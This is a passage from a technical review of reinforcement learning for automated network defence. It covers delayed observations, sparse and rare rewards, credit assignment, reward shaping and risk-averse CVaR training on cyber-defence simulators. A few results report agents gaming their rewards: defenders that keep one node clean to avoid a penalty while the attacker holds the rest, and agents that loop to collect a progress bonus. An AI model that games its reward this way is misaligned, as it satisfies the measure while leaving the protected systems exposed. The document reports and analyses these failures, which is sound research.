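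A simple case produces the same expression. Suppose the state is a number that changes by a normally distributed random amount at each step, and the best action is $L_\pi$ times the state. The agent loses $L_Q$ points for each unit of error in its action. If its belief about the state has standard deviation $\sigma$, its best guess is off by $0.80\,\sigma$ on average, so it loses $0.80\,L_QL_\pi\sigma$ per step. Here $\sigma$ grows with the square root of the delay, so quadrupling the delay doubles the loss.

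The theorem proves only that such processes exist, so it gives no minimum loss for any particular network. Network defence also fits its assumptions poorly, since restoring a machine next to the compromised one is much less useful than restoring the compromised one.

### How fast are real intruders?

The security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant publish figures on the timing of attacks. CrowdStrike measures *breakout time*, the time an intruder takes to reach a second machine, which averaged 29 minutes for criminal intruders. Mandiant measures *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects it. It also measures how long the group that first breaks in takes to hand its access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang.

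| Measure | 2025 | Earlier | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, average | 29 minutes | about 48 minutes (2024) | criminal intrusions seen by CrowdStrike |
| Hand-off to a second group, median | 22 seconds | more than 8 hours (2022) | Mandiant investigations |
| Dwell time, median | 14 days | 11 days (2024) | Mandiant investigations |
| Dwell time for espionage, median | 122 days | not given | Mandiant investigations |

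The 48-minute figure follows from CrowdStrike's statement that speed rose by 65%. These figures come from the companies' own cases, which may not be typical, and dwell time covers only intrusions that were eventually discovered. The median dwell time is about 700 times the average breakout time, but the two describe different sets of intrusions.

Dwell time also includes much more than observation delay, such as the wait for enough evidence to tell an attack from normal traffic and the time lost when nobody follows up an alert. Mandiant (2026) links the recent rise in dwell time to intruders who hide in edge devices, which typically lack standard monitoring, so the signal may never arrive. Kutscher reports that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used on such devices, stayed for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly delete logs after 90 days, so the record of the break-in is often gone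 by the time anyone looks.

Faster reporting would therefore do little against a spy who stays for months, but it could help a great deal against criminals. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a 5-minute response came too late in 16% of intrusions. If the alert also takes 5 minutes to arrive, the figure rises to 29%. In one intrusion described by CrowdStrike, data theft began within four minutes of the initial access, so a 5-minute response would have been too late even with an immediate alert.

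The 22 seconds measure the hand-off between the two groups, not the time until damage starts. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so the second group can start as soon as it connects. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. This would save time, but teams would be acting on weaker evidence and responding to more false alarms.

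### Predicting the present

*Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) sorts methods for handling delay into three families. The first adds recent actions to the agent's input, as in the enlarged state. The second predicts the present state from old observations, and the third deals with random or partly hidden delays.

Karamzade and colleagues compared several approaches on simulated robots. They built on Dreamer-V3, a system that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy inside that model. The table gives average scores over five training runs on a task where a two-legged robot has to run fast.

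| What the policy receives | 2 steps late | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last known state and the actions since | 633 | 600 | 447 | 418 |
| Last known state only | 666 | 648 | 496 | 337 |
| Predicted present state | 669 | 535 | 304 | 204 |
| Predicted present state, after training without delay | 596 | 373 | 174 | 120 |

With a two-step delay, the methods hardly differ. With a 20-step delay, the policy trained without delay scored less than a third as much as the one that received its own recent actions, so at least 298 of the points it lost were avoidable.

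Much of the remaining decline was probably also avoidable. The simulated physics is deterministic, so once the first observation arrives, a perfect model could calculate the robot's present state exactly. The models were imperfect and predicted one step at a time, so errors accumulated. If each predicted step were right 95% of the time, a chain of 20 would be entirely right only 36% of the time. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) aims to reduce this accumulation by predicting all the unseen states together. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a similar predictor on stored records, in which the true state at each step is known.

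Predicting an attacker is harder than predicting a robot, because the attacker makes choices and the defender has incomplete information even about the past. Karamzade and colleagues tested the effect of incomplete information by hiding some of a robot's speed readings at a five-step delay. Two methods inferred the missing speeds from earlier observations, but the performance of a third, DC-AC, fell sharply. None of the tests involved network defence, so they don't show how much a cyber defender could recover.

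*Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) reports that learning can improve when the critic, the part of the system that estimates returns, uses observations that arrived after the action. The policy still receives only late observations, so the best return it could achieve is unchanged. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) gives a bound with a similar implication for robots that commit to several actions at a time: the loss that remains after learning is at most a fixed multiple of the return an ideal policy would lose because of the delay.

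Liotet and colleagues first train an expert without delay, then train a delayed policy to imitate it from the enlarged state. At a five-step delay, this method learned faster than nearly all the alternatives they tested, although on two of the robot tasks it ended well below the expert. Exact imitation would be dangerous where mistakes are permanent, because the policy picks each action as often as the expert would, given the belief about the current state. In the three-state example with $\delta=2\%$, it would choose $a_1$ 98% of the time and $a_2$ 2% of the time. It would then be right at each step with probability $0.98^2+0.02^2\approx 96\%$ and survive 100 steps with probability about 2%, compared with 13% for always choosing $a_1$. An imitator that always takes its most probable action would choose $a_1$ every time and keep the 13% chance.

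## How do late and rare rewards affect what the agent learns?

A penalty can arrive long after the mistake that caused it. In CAGE-2, a defender that ignores a compromised server at step 10 might not lose the operational server until step 60. Unlike a late observation, a late reward hides nothing that the defender needs when it acts, because a policy chooses actions from observations alone. It therefore doesn't raise the floor on losses. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove a version of this for returns without discounting: if rewards move to other steps but each episode's total stays the same, the best policies stay the same too. (An outage that reveals an intruder is different, because it is also an observation.)

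Late rewards make learning slow and noisy, so the policy may still make avoidable mistakes when training stops. In a test, the losses from these mistakes look just like losses that no policy could have avoided.

### Which action gets the blame?

Working out which actions caused a reward is called *credit assignment*. Suppose a CAGE-2 defender usually scores −13, but after ignoring the server at step 10 it scores −70. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, changes the network's weights in the direction

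$$\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\,(G-b)$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely, $G$ is the return of the whole episode and $b$ is a typical return. Here $G-b=-57$ for every step, so the update makes all 100 actions less likely, including the 99 harmless ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the opposite case of a robot that reaches its goal in ten actions and gets equal credit for all ten, useful or not. Harmless actions also occur in good episodes, so over many episodes these errors cancel out.

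Two refinements speed this up. The algorithm can count only the rewards that follow an action, which clears the actions taken after the damage was done. It can also train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return still to come. PPO normally uses both. At each step it calculates a surprise $\delta_t$, the amount by which things turned out better or worse than the critic expected, and then adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

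$$\delta_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

$V$ is the critic's estimate, and the setting $\lambda$ reduces noise by giving less weight to distant surprises. Bates and colleagues trained their PPO defenders with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, so a surprise 10 steps later gets 54% of the weight of an immediate one, a surprise 50 steps later gets under 5%, and one 100 steps later gets 0.2%.

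These weights do little harm if the critic detects the danger early. If its estimate drops at step 11 because an ignored compromise usually ends badly, the prediction error occurs at that step and is assigned to the right action. But if the attacker's progress raises no alert, the estimate hardly changes until the penalties start at step 60. The weights then reduce the 57-point error to less than 3 points for the mistake at step 11, which is about the size of the ordinary variation between episodes.

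### What discounting leaves out

Discounting has a separate effect, because it changes which policy is best. With $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for 0.7%. Suppose a defender can pay 1 point now to prevent a certain loss of 10 points $k$ steps later. The discounted objective favours paying only if

$$10\times 0.99^k>1\quad\Rightarrow\quad k<229$$

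In a 500-step episode of CAGE-4, a perfectly trained agent would therefore skip some precautions that save nine points each. Longer training would not help, because the agent already acts optimally for its objective. If a step represents 30 seconds, the cut-off is just under two hours.

Hicks and colleagues warn that fixed-length episodes have a similar effect, since an agent cannot learn about consequences that come after the last step. Some intruders wait months after gaining access before they attack. The workshop recommends justifying the episode length from the problem, and considering a formulation without a fixed end where the threat is long-term.

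Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would make a penalty 500 steps away count for 61%, but it also lets in more noise. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives a simple limit: if the mean square of each reward is at most $\sigma^2$, the variance of the discounted sum is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises this limit a hundredfold. The limit allows for the worst case, in which all the rewards rise and fall together. If the rewards are independent, the variance rises about tenfold.

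### How noise builds up

Suppose an action improves a later reward by 1 point, and each step in between adds an independent random gain or loss with a standard deviation of 1. After $k$ steps, the noise has a variance of $k$. The agent has to try this action and an alternative in about $8k$ episodes each before the average difference between them reaches twice its standard error. Each action therefore needs about 8 episodes if the benefit comes after one step, 800 if it comes after 100 steps and 4,000 if it comes after 500. In a network, the noise can grow faster because a compromised machine tends to stay compromised.

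Learning is harder still if the agent receives only one number per episode. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses a task with $H$ steps and two actions at each step, one slightly better than the other. The learner sees only one label per episode, which is either 0 or $H$ and equals the true return on average. The label's standard deviation is about $H/2$, compared with at most ½ for a single reward between 0 and 1. Finding the better action at each step therefore takes roughly $H^2$ times as many episodes as it would with separate rewards, or 10,000 times as many for 100 steps. With the exact sum of independent rewards as the label, the factor for 100 steps would be about 100, so much of the increase comes from using a label with only two possible values.

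Learning from totals alone can still be feasible. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs a number of episodes that grows with the cube of the episode length, provided that the agent's function classes can represent the rewards and values and that a modest set of situations covers what its policies might encounter. The paper also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from totals takes exponentially more episodes than learning from separate rewards as the number of unknown reward parameters grows. Such problems may be unusual, but they rule out a general guarantee that late rewards slow learning only moderately.

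### Why rare disasters are hard to learn from

As a defender improves, disasters become rarer, so each training run contains fewer examples of them. Suppose the defender loses 100 points in a disaster, ordinary returns have a standard deviation of 4, and a safer action would halve the chance of disaster. The table shows how many episodes with each action are needed for the difference in average return to reach twice its standard error.

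| Chance of disaster with the riskier action | Average gain from the safer action | Episodes needed per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 225 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 75,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 5.4 million |

The first tenfold drop in the chance of disaster multiplies the number of episodes required by about 13. The last one, shown in the final row, multiplies it by 71, because ordinary variation now obscures the difference. For comparison, Le and Stadler's training runs had 40,000 episodes each.

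The safer action usually also reduces the agent's reward when no disaster occurs. If each update uses 100 episodes and disaster occurs in one episode out of 1,000, about nine updates in ten contain no disaster. In those updates the precaution brings a penalty and no visible benefit, so training shifts the policy away from it until the next disaster.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same problem in self-driving cars. They divide the training data into a rare critical part, with share $\rho$, and ordinary data that on average contribute nothing to the gradient. If the gradient is typically as large in ordinary data as in critical data, including the ordinary data multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by at least $1/\rho$, or at least 1,000 when $\rho=0.001$. The assumption about gradient size is most plausible early in training, when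 the network's weights are still close to random.

Discarding the ordinary data would remove this noise, but someone first has to identify the critical data. Liu and Feng point out that the agent needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what prevented a crash. For a network defender, near misses would include episodes in which the attacker gained root access on an enterprise server and went no further. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) warns that noise from extremely rare cases could produce bad policies, and handles such cases with fixed safety constraints instead of learning.

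Running more simulations alone gives diminishing returns. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) notes that a fixed number of randomly chosen tests finds fewer failures as a policy improves. If the disaster rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, a run of 25,000 episodes contains two or three disasters instead of 250.

### Five rewards in Yawning Titan

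Designers can choose a reward that arrives early and often. Bates and colleagues compared five rewards, again using 25 training runs per setting and evaluating every agent by the ground-truth score. The table gives averages over five network sizes (17.4 nodes on average) and three turn orders, with decoys available.

| Reward per step | Compromised nodes, PPO | Worst 5% of episodes, PPO | Compromised nodes, DQN |
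|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.12 |
| +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.48 |
| −1 per compromised node, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 5.44 |
| −1 per compromised node | 6.29 | 6.60 | 3.80 |
| −1 if all nodes are compromised | 10.29 | 10.90 | 5.98 |

Bates and colleagues call the first two rewards and the last one *sparse* because they depend on only one or two states of the network. But the first two are not rare. When the attacker moves first, a good defender ends every step with a clean network and earns a point each time, so it gets immediate feedback on almost everything it does.

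The same reward for a clean network works less well when it is hard to earn. An earlier version of the study by Bates and colleagues includes a setting in which the defender moves first and has no decoys. A step can then end with a clean network only if the attacker does nothing, which it does in 10% of steps. On the 50-node network, defenders trained with this sparse reward let the attacker hold 12.7 nodes on average, compared with 8.3 for defenders trained with a dense reward that penalised them for each compromised node. Even so, 2 of the 25 sparse-reward runs found the best possible policy, while none of the 25 dense-reward runs did.

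The penalty for total compromise gave the worst results. Bates and colleagues explain that the penalty occurs less often as the defender improves, so the agent has less to learn from. Another, simpler explanation is that a defender can avoid the penalty entirely by keeping a single node clean at the end of each step. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained with this penalty had an average return of 0.0, the best possible, while the attacker held 9.3 nodes. Better credit assignment would not have made these agents protect the other nodes, because they had already learned to maximise their reward, which did not depend on those nodes.

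### Does a sparse reward lower the risk in MiniCAGE?

MiniCAGE is a better test because its negative reward penalises the severe outcome itself, disruption of the operational server. Bates and colleagues trained PPO defenders on four rewards against the B-line attacker, for 2.5 million steps per run. The last four columns show averages per 100-step episode.

| Reward in training | Compromised machines per step | Same, worst 5% of episodes | Impacts on operational server | Root on operational server | Root on enterprise machines | Root on user machines |
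|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for a mostly clean network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 20.64 |
| Same, plus −1 for disruption | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 3.94 | 2.72 | 22.16 |
| −1 for disruption only | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 11.55 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| Standard CAGE-2 penalties | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 8.12 | 21.80 | 4.20 |

The defenders penalised only for disruption suffered the most disruption, nearly five Impacts per episode. Almost all of it was avoidable, since the defenders in the last row had the same sensors and actions and faced the same attacker. Unless a few failed runs produced most of the Impacts, the penalty was frequent, so the problem was probably that it came too late. The defenders' use of Restore supports this explanation. They aimed 60% of their Restores at the operational server, compared with 14% for defenders trained on the standard penalties. They had apparently learned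 to respond just before the penalty, but not to stop the attacker earlier on its path.

There were nine times as many Impacts with the penalty for disruption added to the positive reward. It is hard to see why the penalty would cause this increase. A single failed run out of 25 could account for it if the attacker disrupted the server in more than half of that run's steps.

From results like these, Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards give lower-risk policies if they match the defender's goal and the agent can earn them often. The Yawning Titan tails support this, but in MiniCAGE the positive reward led to a heavier tail than the standard penalties did, and to nine times as many Impacts. The tail was heavier with DQN as well as with PPO. The DQN values were 2.97 for the positive reward and 2.32 for the standard penalties.

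Bates and colleagues defend the positive reward, arguing that a real organisation is better off with an intruder confined to office computers, even if disruption is slightly more common. With the positive reward, the attacker got root 22 times per episode, mostly on user machines, which have the fewest privileges. With the standard penalties, the attacker got root 34 times per episode, including 22 times on enterprise machines and 8 times on the operational server.

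This argument is reasonable for security in general, because an intruder with root on the operational server could do harm that the simulator does not penalise, such as copying data. The low rate of disruption under the standard penalties also depends on the attacker needing another step after it gets root. A faster attacker might not leave the defender time to respond.

But if the severe outcome is disruption of the operational server, the positive reward made it more likely. It seems to have left these defenders poorly prepared for the last stage of an attack. They suffered 0.28 Impacts for every 0.33 times the attacker got root on the server, whereas the others suffered 0.03 for every 8.12. Defenders that usually stop the attacker early get little practice at saving the server. The positive reward also gives them no particular reason to save it quickly, since they lose the same single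 point per step for a disrupted server as for any other compromise outside the user subnet.

The true rate of disruption may be higher than 0.28, because the event counts may leave out some of the worst policies or episodes. The extra Impacts that were counted explain only a little of these defenders' worse mean score on the standard CAGE-2 penalties. These defenders also used 19 fewer Restores per episode than defenders trained on the standard penalties, which should have raised their score by 19 points.

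### Moving the feedback closer to the action

Designers who want earlier feedback without changing the goal can use *potential-based shaping*. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add a bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is −5 while the attacker has root on an enterprise server and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=0.99$, the defender loses 4.95 points as soon as the attacker gets root, and gains 5 when it restores the server. It cannot profit by letting the attacker back in, because the terms cancel over an episode of $T$ steps:

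$$F(s_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same for every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the final term must also be independent of the agent's actions, which designers usually ensure by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Otherwise, in a 100-step episode with $\gamma=0.99$, 37% of the final potential would remain in the return.

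Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build such a potential for a defender that cannot see the whole network. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows that the cancellation also works for agents with a limited view, because it holds for every possible sequence of states. The trainer can calculate the potential from the simulator's true state, which the agent never sees. It is harder to establish whether the bonus helps the agent learn.

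Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with PPO agents that see only a small area around themselves and must cross a grid through a single gap in a line of lava. Touching the lava ends the episode. One shaping potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the distance along the shortest safe path. With the larger of two fields of view, success averaged 84% over training with the shortest-path potential, 56% without shaping and 45% with the straight-line potential. The last two did not differ reliably.

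Both potentials increased deaths early in training. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava with the straight-line potential and 29% with the shortest-path one, compared with 22.5% without shaping. The potential is negative until the episode ends, when it becomes zero, so dying brings an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned about 0.5 points and the best step forward about 0.12. Dying is still never the best policy, because the bonuses for a whole episode add up to the same amount either way, but an agent at the start of training has not learned this yet.

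The CAGE simulators run for a fixed number of steps, so a defender cannot collect such a bonus by losing early. Other failures could still occur there. In an easier task, with a wall instead of lava and the smaller view, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not find the cause. They also tried a bonus for progress towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. All 20 agents trained with it failed, and most ended up moving in loops to collect the bonus repeatedly.

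### Working out the blame after the episode

Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead use *return redistribution*. A second network learns to predict an episode's total return from the states and actions so far, and each step receives the change in this prediction as its reward. If the prediction falls from −13 to −70 when the defender ignores a compromised server, that step receives −57 immediately and the later penalties disappear. In the ideal case, the expected future reward is zero, so the agent can judge an action by the average immediate reward it produces.

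On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, this method learned exponentially faster than standard temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate from the next one. Adding it to PPO also improved Atari scores, most clearly in games with late rewards. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which addresses the same problem, still uses it as a baseline.

Even a poor redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that proving that training will reach one of them is difficult. Redistribution also does little about the rarity of disasters, because the prediction network has to learn what leads to them from the examples in its training data. If there are only two or three, it may attribute a disaster to the wrong step.

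### A critic that sees the true state

The critic is needed only during training, so in a simulator it can receive the true state of the network while the policy receives only the alerts. It could then lower its estimate of future reward as soon as an attacker gains root access without triggering an alert, which would link the expected loss to that step. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) proves, for a simple class of critics, that giving the critic the true state removes the errors that arise when different situations look the same in the agent's memory.

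If the policy has a memory, a critic needs more than the true state to estimate expected returns correctly. Suppose the attacker has root on a server in two episodes, but the defender has seen an alert in only one of them. The defender is about to restore the server only in that episode, so the expected returns differ even though the state is the same. A critic that sees only the state has to give both the same value, which biases the policy's updates. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) proves that giving the critic the policy's memory along with the state removes this bias.

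The experiments used a simulated drone that chases another drone using a camera, with 20 training runs per critic. In an open arena, the new critic did about as well as one that saw only the state. In an arena where a wall could hide the target, it did slightly better. It also learned faster than a critic with its own memory. But with every critic that led to successful learning, the drone still crashed into the wall in roughly 35 to 40% of episodes.

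## Can training for the worst cases remove the severe outcomes?

Ordinary training maximises the mean return, on which a rare disaster has little effect. Training can instead maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst few per cent of episodes. This can make severe outcomes rarer or milder, but usually lowers the return somewhat in ordinary episodes. It does not change the defender's sensors, actions or timing, so it cannot reduce severe outcomes below the minimum set by those limits.

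### What a better tail costs

The earlier CAGE-2 defender has a return of −13 in ordinary episodes and −150 in the 2% of episodes when the attacker disrupts the operational server. Suppose it can either wait, as before, or use routine Restores, which subtract 5 points from each episode's return but cut the chance of disruption to 0.5%.

| Option | Episodes with disruption | Mean return | 5% CVaR |
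|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2% | −15.7 | −67.8 |
| Restore routinely | 0.5% | −18.7 | −31.7 |

Training for the mean favours waiting, while training for the 5% CVaR favours the routine Restores. The defender trained for the CVaR gives up 2.9 points per episode and still loses the server once in 200 episodes. It would give up as many as 41 points per episode for the same reduction in risk, whereas a defender trained for the mean would give up only 2.

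A better CVaR doesn't always mean fewer severe outcomes. If a policy lost the server in 4% of episodes but recovered quickly, with a return of −60 each time, its 5% CVaR would be −50.6. That is better than the CVaR for waiting, even though the server goes down twice as often. Designers who want to limit how often the server is lost have to constrain that probability directly.

### Learning from the worst episodes

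The simplest method runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst 5% and learns only from those. The update changes the network's weights in the direction

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(G-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\ \Big|\ G\le\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big]$$

where $G$ is the return of an episode and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ is the return that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$. The first factor is never positive, so each kept episode makes its own actions less likely, and the worst episodes do so most strongly. Episodes in which the defender averted a disaster contribute nothing.

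Learning this way is noisy because a batch of 100 episodes leaves only five to learn from. Some batches contain no disruption at all, and the update then reacts to small differences between ordinary episodes. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, use an error limit that David Brown proved in 2007. For returns that span a range $R$, the true tail is worse than the estimate from $n$ episodes by more than

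$$R\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the range with 95% confidence takes about 41,000 episodes for the 5% CVaR. The corresponding guarantee for the mean takes 150. Both figures allow for the least favourable distribution, so fewer episodes are often enough in practice.

### Why the defender has to remember its losses

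A policy that maximises the CVaR of the whole return may have to act differently in two identical situations, depending on how many points it has already lost. Suppose the defender has lost 150 points by mid-episode in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest, and the network is now clean in both cases. The defender can take a precaution and lose 3 points, or skip it and face a 2% chance of losing 50 points, an average loss of 1 point.

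The best policy for the 10% CVaR skips the precaution after a bad start and takes it otherwise. Its CVaR is −77, compared with −78 for always taking the precaution and −85 for never taking it. Episodes that start badly are in the worst 10% whatever happens next, so only their average affects the CVaR. In the other episodes, skipping the precaution would add new bad outcomes to the worst 10%.

The usual solution is to add the return so far to the state. Designers fix a trial threshold $c$, give the agent a final reward of $-\max(c-G,0)/\alpha$, and let it track how many points it can still lose before falling below $c$. With this larger state, the task is an ordinary decision process again, and an outer search finds the best $c$.

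Hidden attackers complicate this, because the defender unknowingly loses points when an attacker holds a machine without triggering an alert. The defender then needs a joint belief over the state of the network and the points lost so far.

### Pessimism at every step

*Iterated* CVaR avoids the need to remember past losses by applying CVaR again at each step:

$$V(b_t)=r(b_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(b_{t+1})\big]$$

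Here $V$ is the value of a belief, and $r(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a_t$ under belief $b_t$. The defender assumes that the next belief will be among the worst it could reach, and assumes the same at the step after that.

Iterated CVaR can be far more pessimistic than CVaR over the whole episode. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking 1 point from the defender at each of 100 steps. The average loss is 5 points per episode, and the CVaR at 5%, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes, is about 10. Iterated CVaR at 5% is 100, because it counts only the worst 5% of outcomes at each step, and the defender loses the point in all of them.

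*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) proves error limits for planning with this measure. The limits loosen quickly as the tail fraction shrinks. For a plan three steps deep, one factor in the limits rises from 6 without risk aversion to 123 with a tail fraction of 10%.

A third version applies CVaR to the defender's uncertainty about the present. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), the planner scores each action by its immediate cost in the worst states that its belief allows, then averages over the future as usual. Any standard planner can therefore use the method if its cost calculation is changed. The error from sampling possible futures no longer depends on the tail fraction $\alpha$, and the error from approximating the belief with particles grows only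 in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The method doesn't control the tail of the whole return, so it may underestimate the risk when bad steps tend to occur together.

### What does CVaR protect against?

CVaR has a second definition, called its dual form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[X]\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x)\le\frac{P(x)}{\alpha}\ \text{ for every outcome } x$$

$P$ gives the probabilities in the simulator. An imaginary opponent may replace them with the least favourable probabilities $Q$, as long as no outcome becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. With a tail fraction of 5%, the limit is a factor of 20. For the waiting defender, the opponent can raise the chance of disruption from 2% to 40%, and the mean becomes

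$$0.4\times(-150)+0.6\times(-13)=-67.8$$

which is the 5% CVaR. Training for CVaR is therefore the same as training for the mean against a bounded error in the probabilities. If real exploits succeed somewhat more often than simulated ones, or real sensors miss more, this gives some protection.

The bound applies to the whole episode, and an attacker with a different strategy can easily exceed it. For example, the impact-focused CAGE-4 attacker goes directly for its goal about four times as often as the standard one, so an episode with three such direct attacks becomes about 60 times as likely, all else being equal. Iterated CVaR covers this attacker because it allows a new change at every step, but this also leads to the extreme pessimism described above.

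No version covers an attack that the simulator leaves out, because the attack's probability there is zero and multiplying it by 20 still gives zero. Pariente and Indelman's work on evaluating policies with a simplified model shows how sensitive the tail is to such gaps. They calculate how bad the true CVaR could be if the distributions of returns under the simplified and true models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at any threshold. If this gap is 2 percentage points between the simulator and the real network, and the lowest possible return is −450, the waiting defender's simulated 5% CVaR of −67.8 could be −243 in reality. With a gap of 5 points it could be −450, so the simulation would put no useful limit on how bad the tail could be.

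CVaR also cannot supply missing information. The opponent changes the probabilities, but the defender receives the same alerts and must still act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart. With the sensor on the made-up host, restoring at every alert misses 40% of compromises. To miss only 4% using a single reading, the defender would also have to restore 90% of the machines without an alert. It would then restore 90% of clean machines too. Risk-averse training can move a defender along this trade-off and may lead it to inspect machines more often, but only better signals can improve the trade-off itself.

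### How pessimism leads to too many restorations

In the earlier example of 10,000 machines, the threshold for restoring a machine was a 20% belief that it was compromised, so the defender restored none of the 109 machines that had an alert. Nine of them were compromised, and the defender lost 5 points for each, 45 in all.

If the defender applies CVaR to its belief about each machine with a tail fraction of 10%, it treats a danger as up to ten times as likely as it is. Its threshold for restoring falls to

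$$b\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha C}{H}=\frac{0.1\times 1}{5}=2\%$$

The agent now restores all 109 machines and loses 109 points instead of 45. This removes all nine compromises, but the users of the 100 clean machines temporarily lose access to them for no benefit.

Judging the network as a whole would prevent this. If the compromises are independent, about 14 of the 109 machines are compromised in the worst 10% of cases, which would lose 70 points, still less than restoring all 109 would. Being pessimistic about each machine separately amounts to assuming that nearly all the alerts are real at once.

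### Tests of risk-averse planning

The 2026 experiments on risk-averse planning under partial observability used small robot and game problems. In LightDark, an agent must reach a goal past obstacles but can locate itself accurately only near lights. In LaserTag, the agent chases an opponent using noisy sensors. In Push, it moves an object past an obstacle, and in PacMan it avoids two ghosts.

Pariente and Indelman modified two standard tree searches to plan with iterated CVaR. Compared with the originals, the modified planners reduced tail risk by 17% and 37% in LaserTag and by 35% and 51% in LightDark. Each result comes from 200 episodes with a tail fraction of 10%. They measured tail risk by iterated CVaR itself, estimated three steps ahead from five sampled futures at a time, so the "worst 10%" was the worst of five.

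The later tests of CVaR over the belief also counted dangerous encounters, such as hitting an obstacle or meeting a ghost. The table shows averages over 500 episodes for POMCPOW, one of the two tree searches. Each cell lists the results for the standard planner, iterated CVaR and CVaR over the belief, in that order.

| Domain | Dangerous encounters per episode | Mean return | 10% CVaR of the return |
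|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 2.28 / 0.31 / 0.45 | −104 / −21 / −23 | −452 / −77 / −86 |
| LaserTag | 4.03 / 0.02 / 0.04 | −1.0 / −5.5 / −4.3 | −83 / −11 / −12 |
| Push | 2.79 / 2.18 / 1.66 | −12.2 / −12.5 / −13.9 | −45 / −33 / −22 |
| PacMan | 0.90 / 0.63 / 0.57 | −9.6 / −6.3 / −14.5 | −68 / −42 / −46 |

Both risk-averse planners improved the tail in every domain, but neither eliminated the dangerous encounters. They came closest in LaserTag, where the danger zone was optional. Entering it gained 10 points 90% of the time and lost 90 points otherwise, for an average gain of zero. In Push, the object had to pass close to the obstacle. The planner with CVaR over the belief cut collisions by 40%, but it reached the goal in only 33% of episodes, compared with 64% for the standard planner. Pariente and Indelman explain that it took detours or gave up, and regard this as the expected effect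 of the chosen tail fraction.

Risk aversion probably does not explain all of the LightDark result. The standard planner's mean was 80 points worse than the risk-averse planner's, which could not happen if the standard planner really maximised the mean. Settings for every planner were chosen using the risk measure, which may have put the standard one at a disadvantage.

Risk aversion can also lower the mean return without improving its tail. With the other tree search, PFT-DPW, using CVaR over the belief lowered the mean return in PacMan from −5.2 to −14.3, while the 10% CVaR stayed at about −43. Ghost collisions still fell, from 0.73 to 0.53 per episode.

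### Operating budgets in CAGE-4

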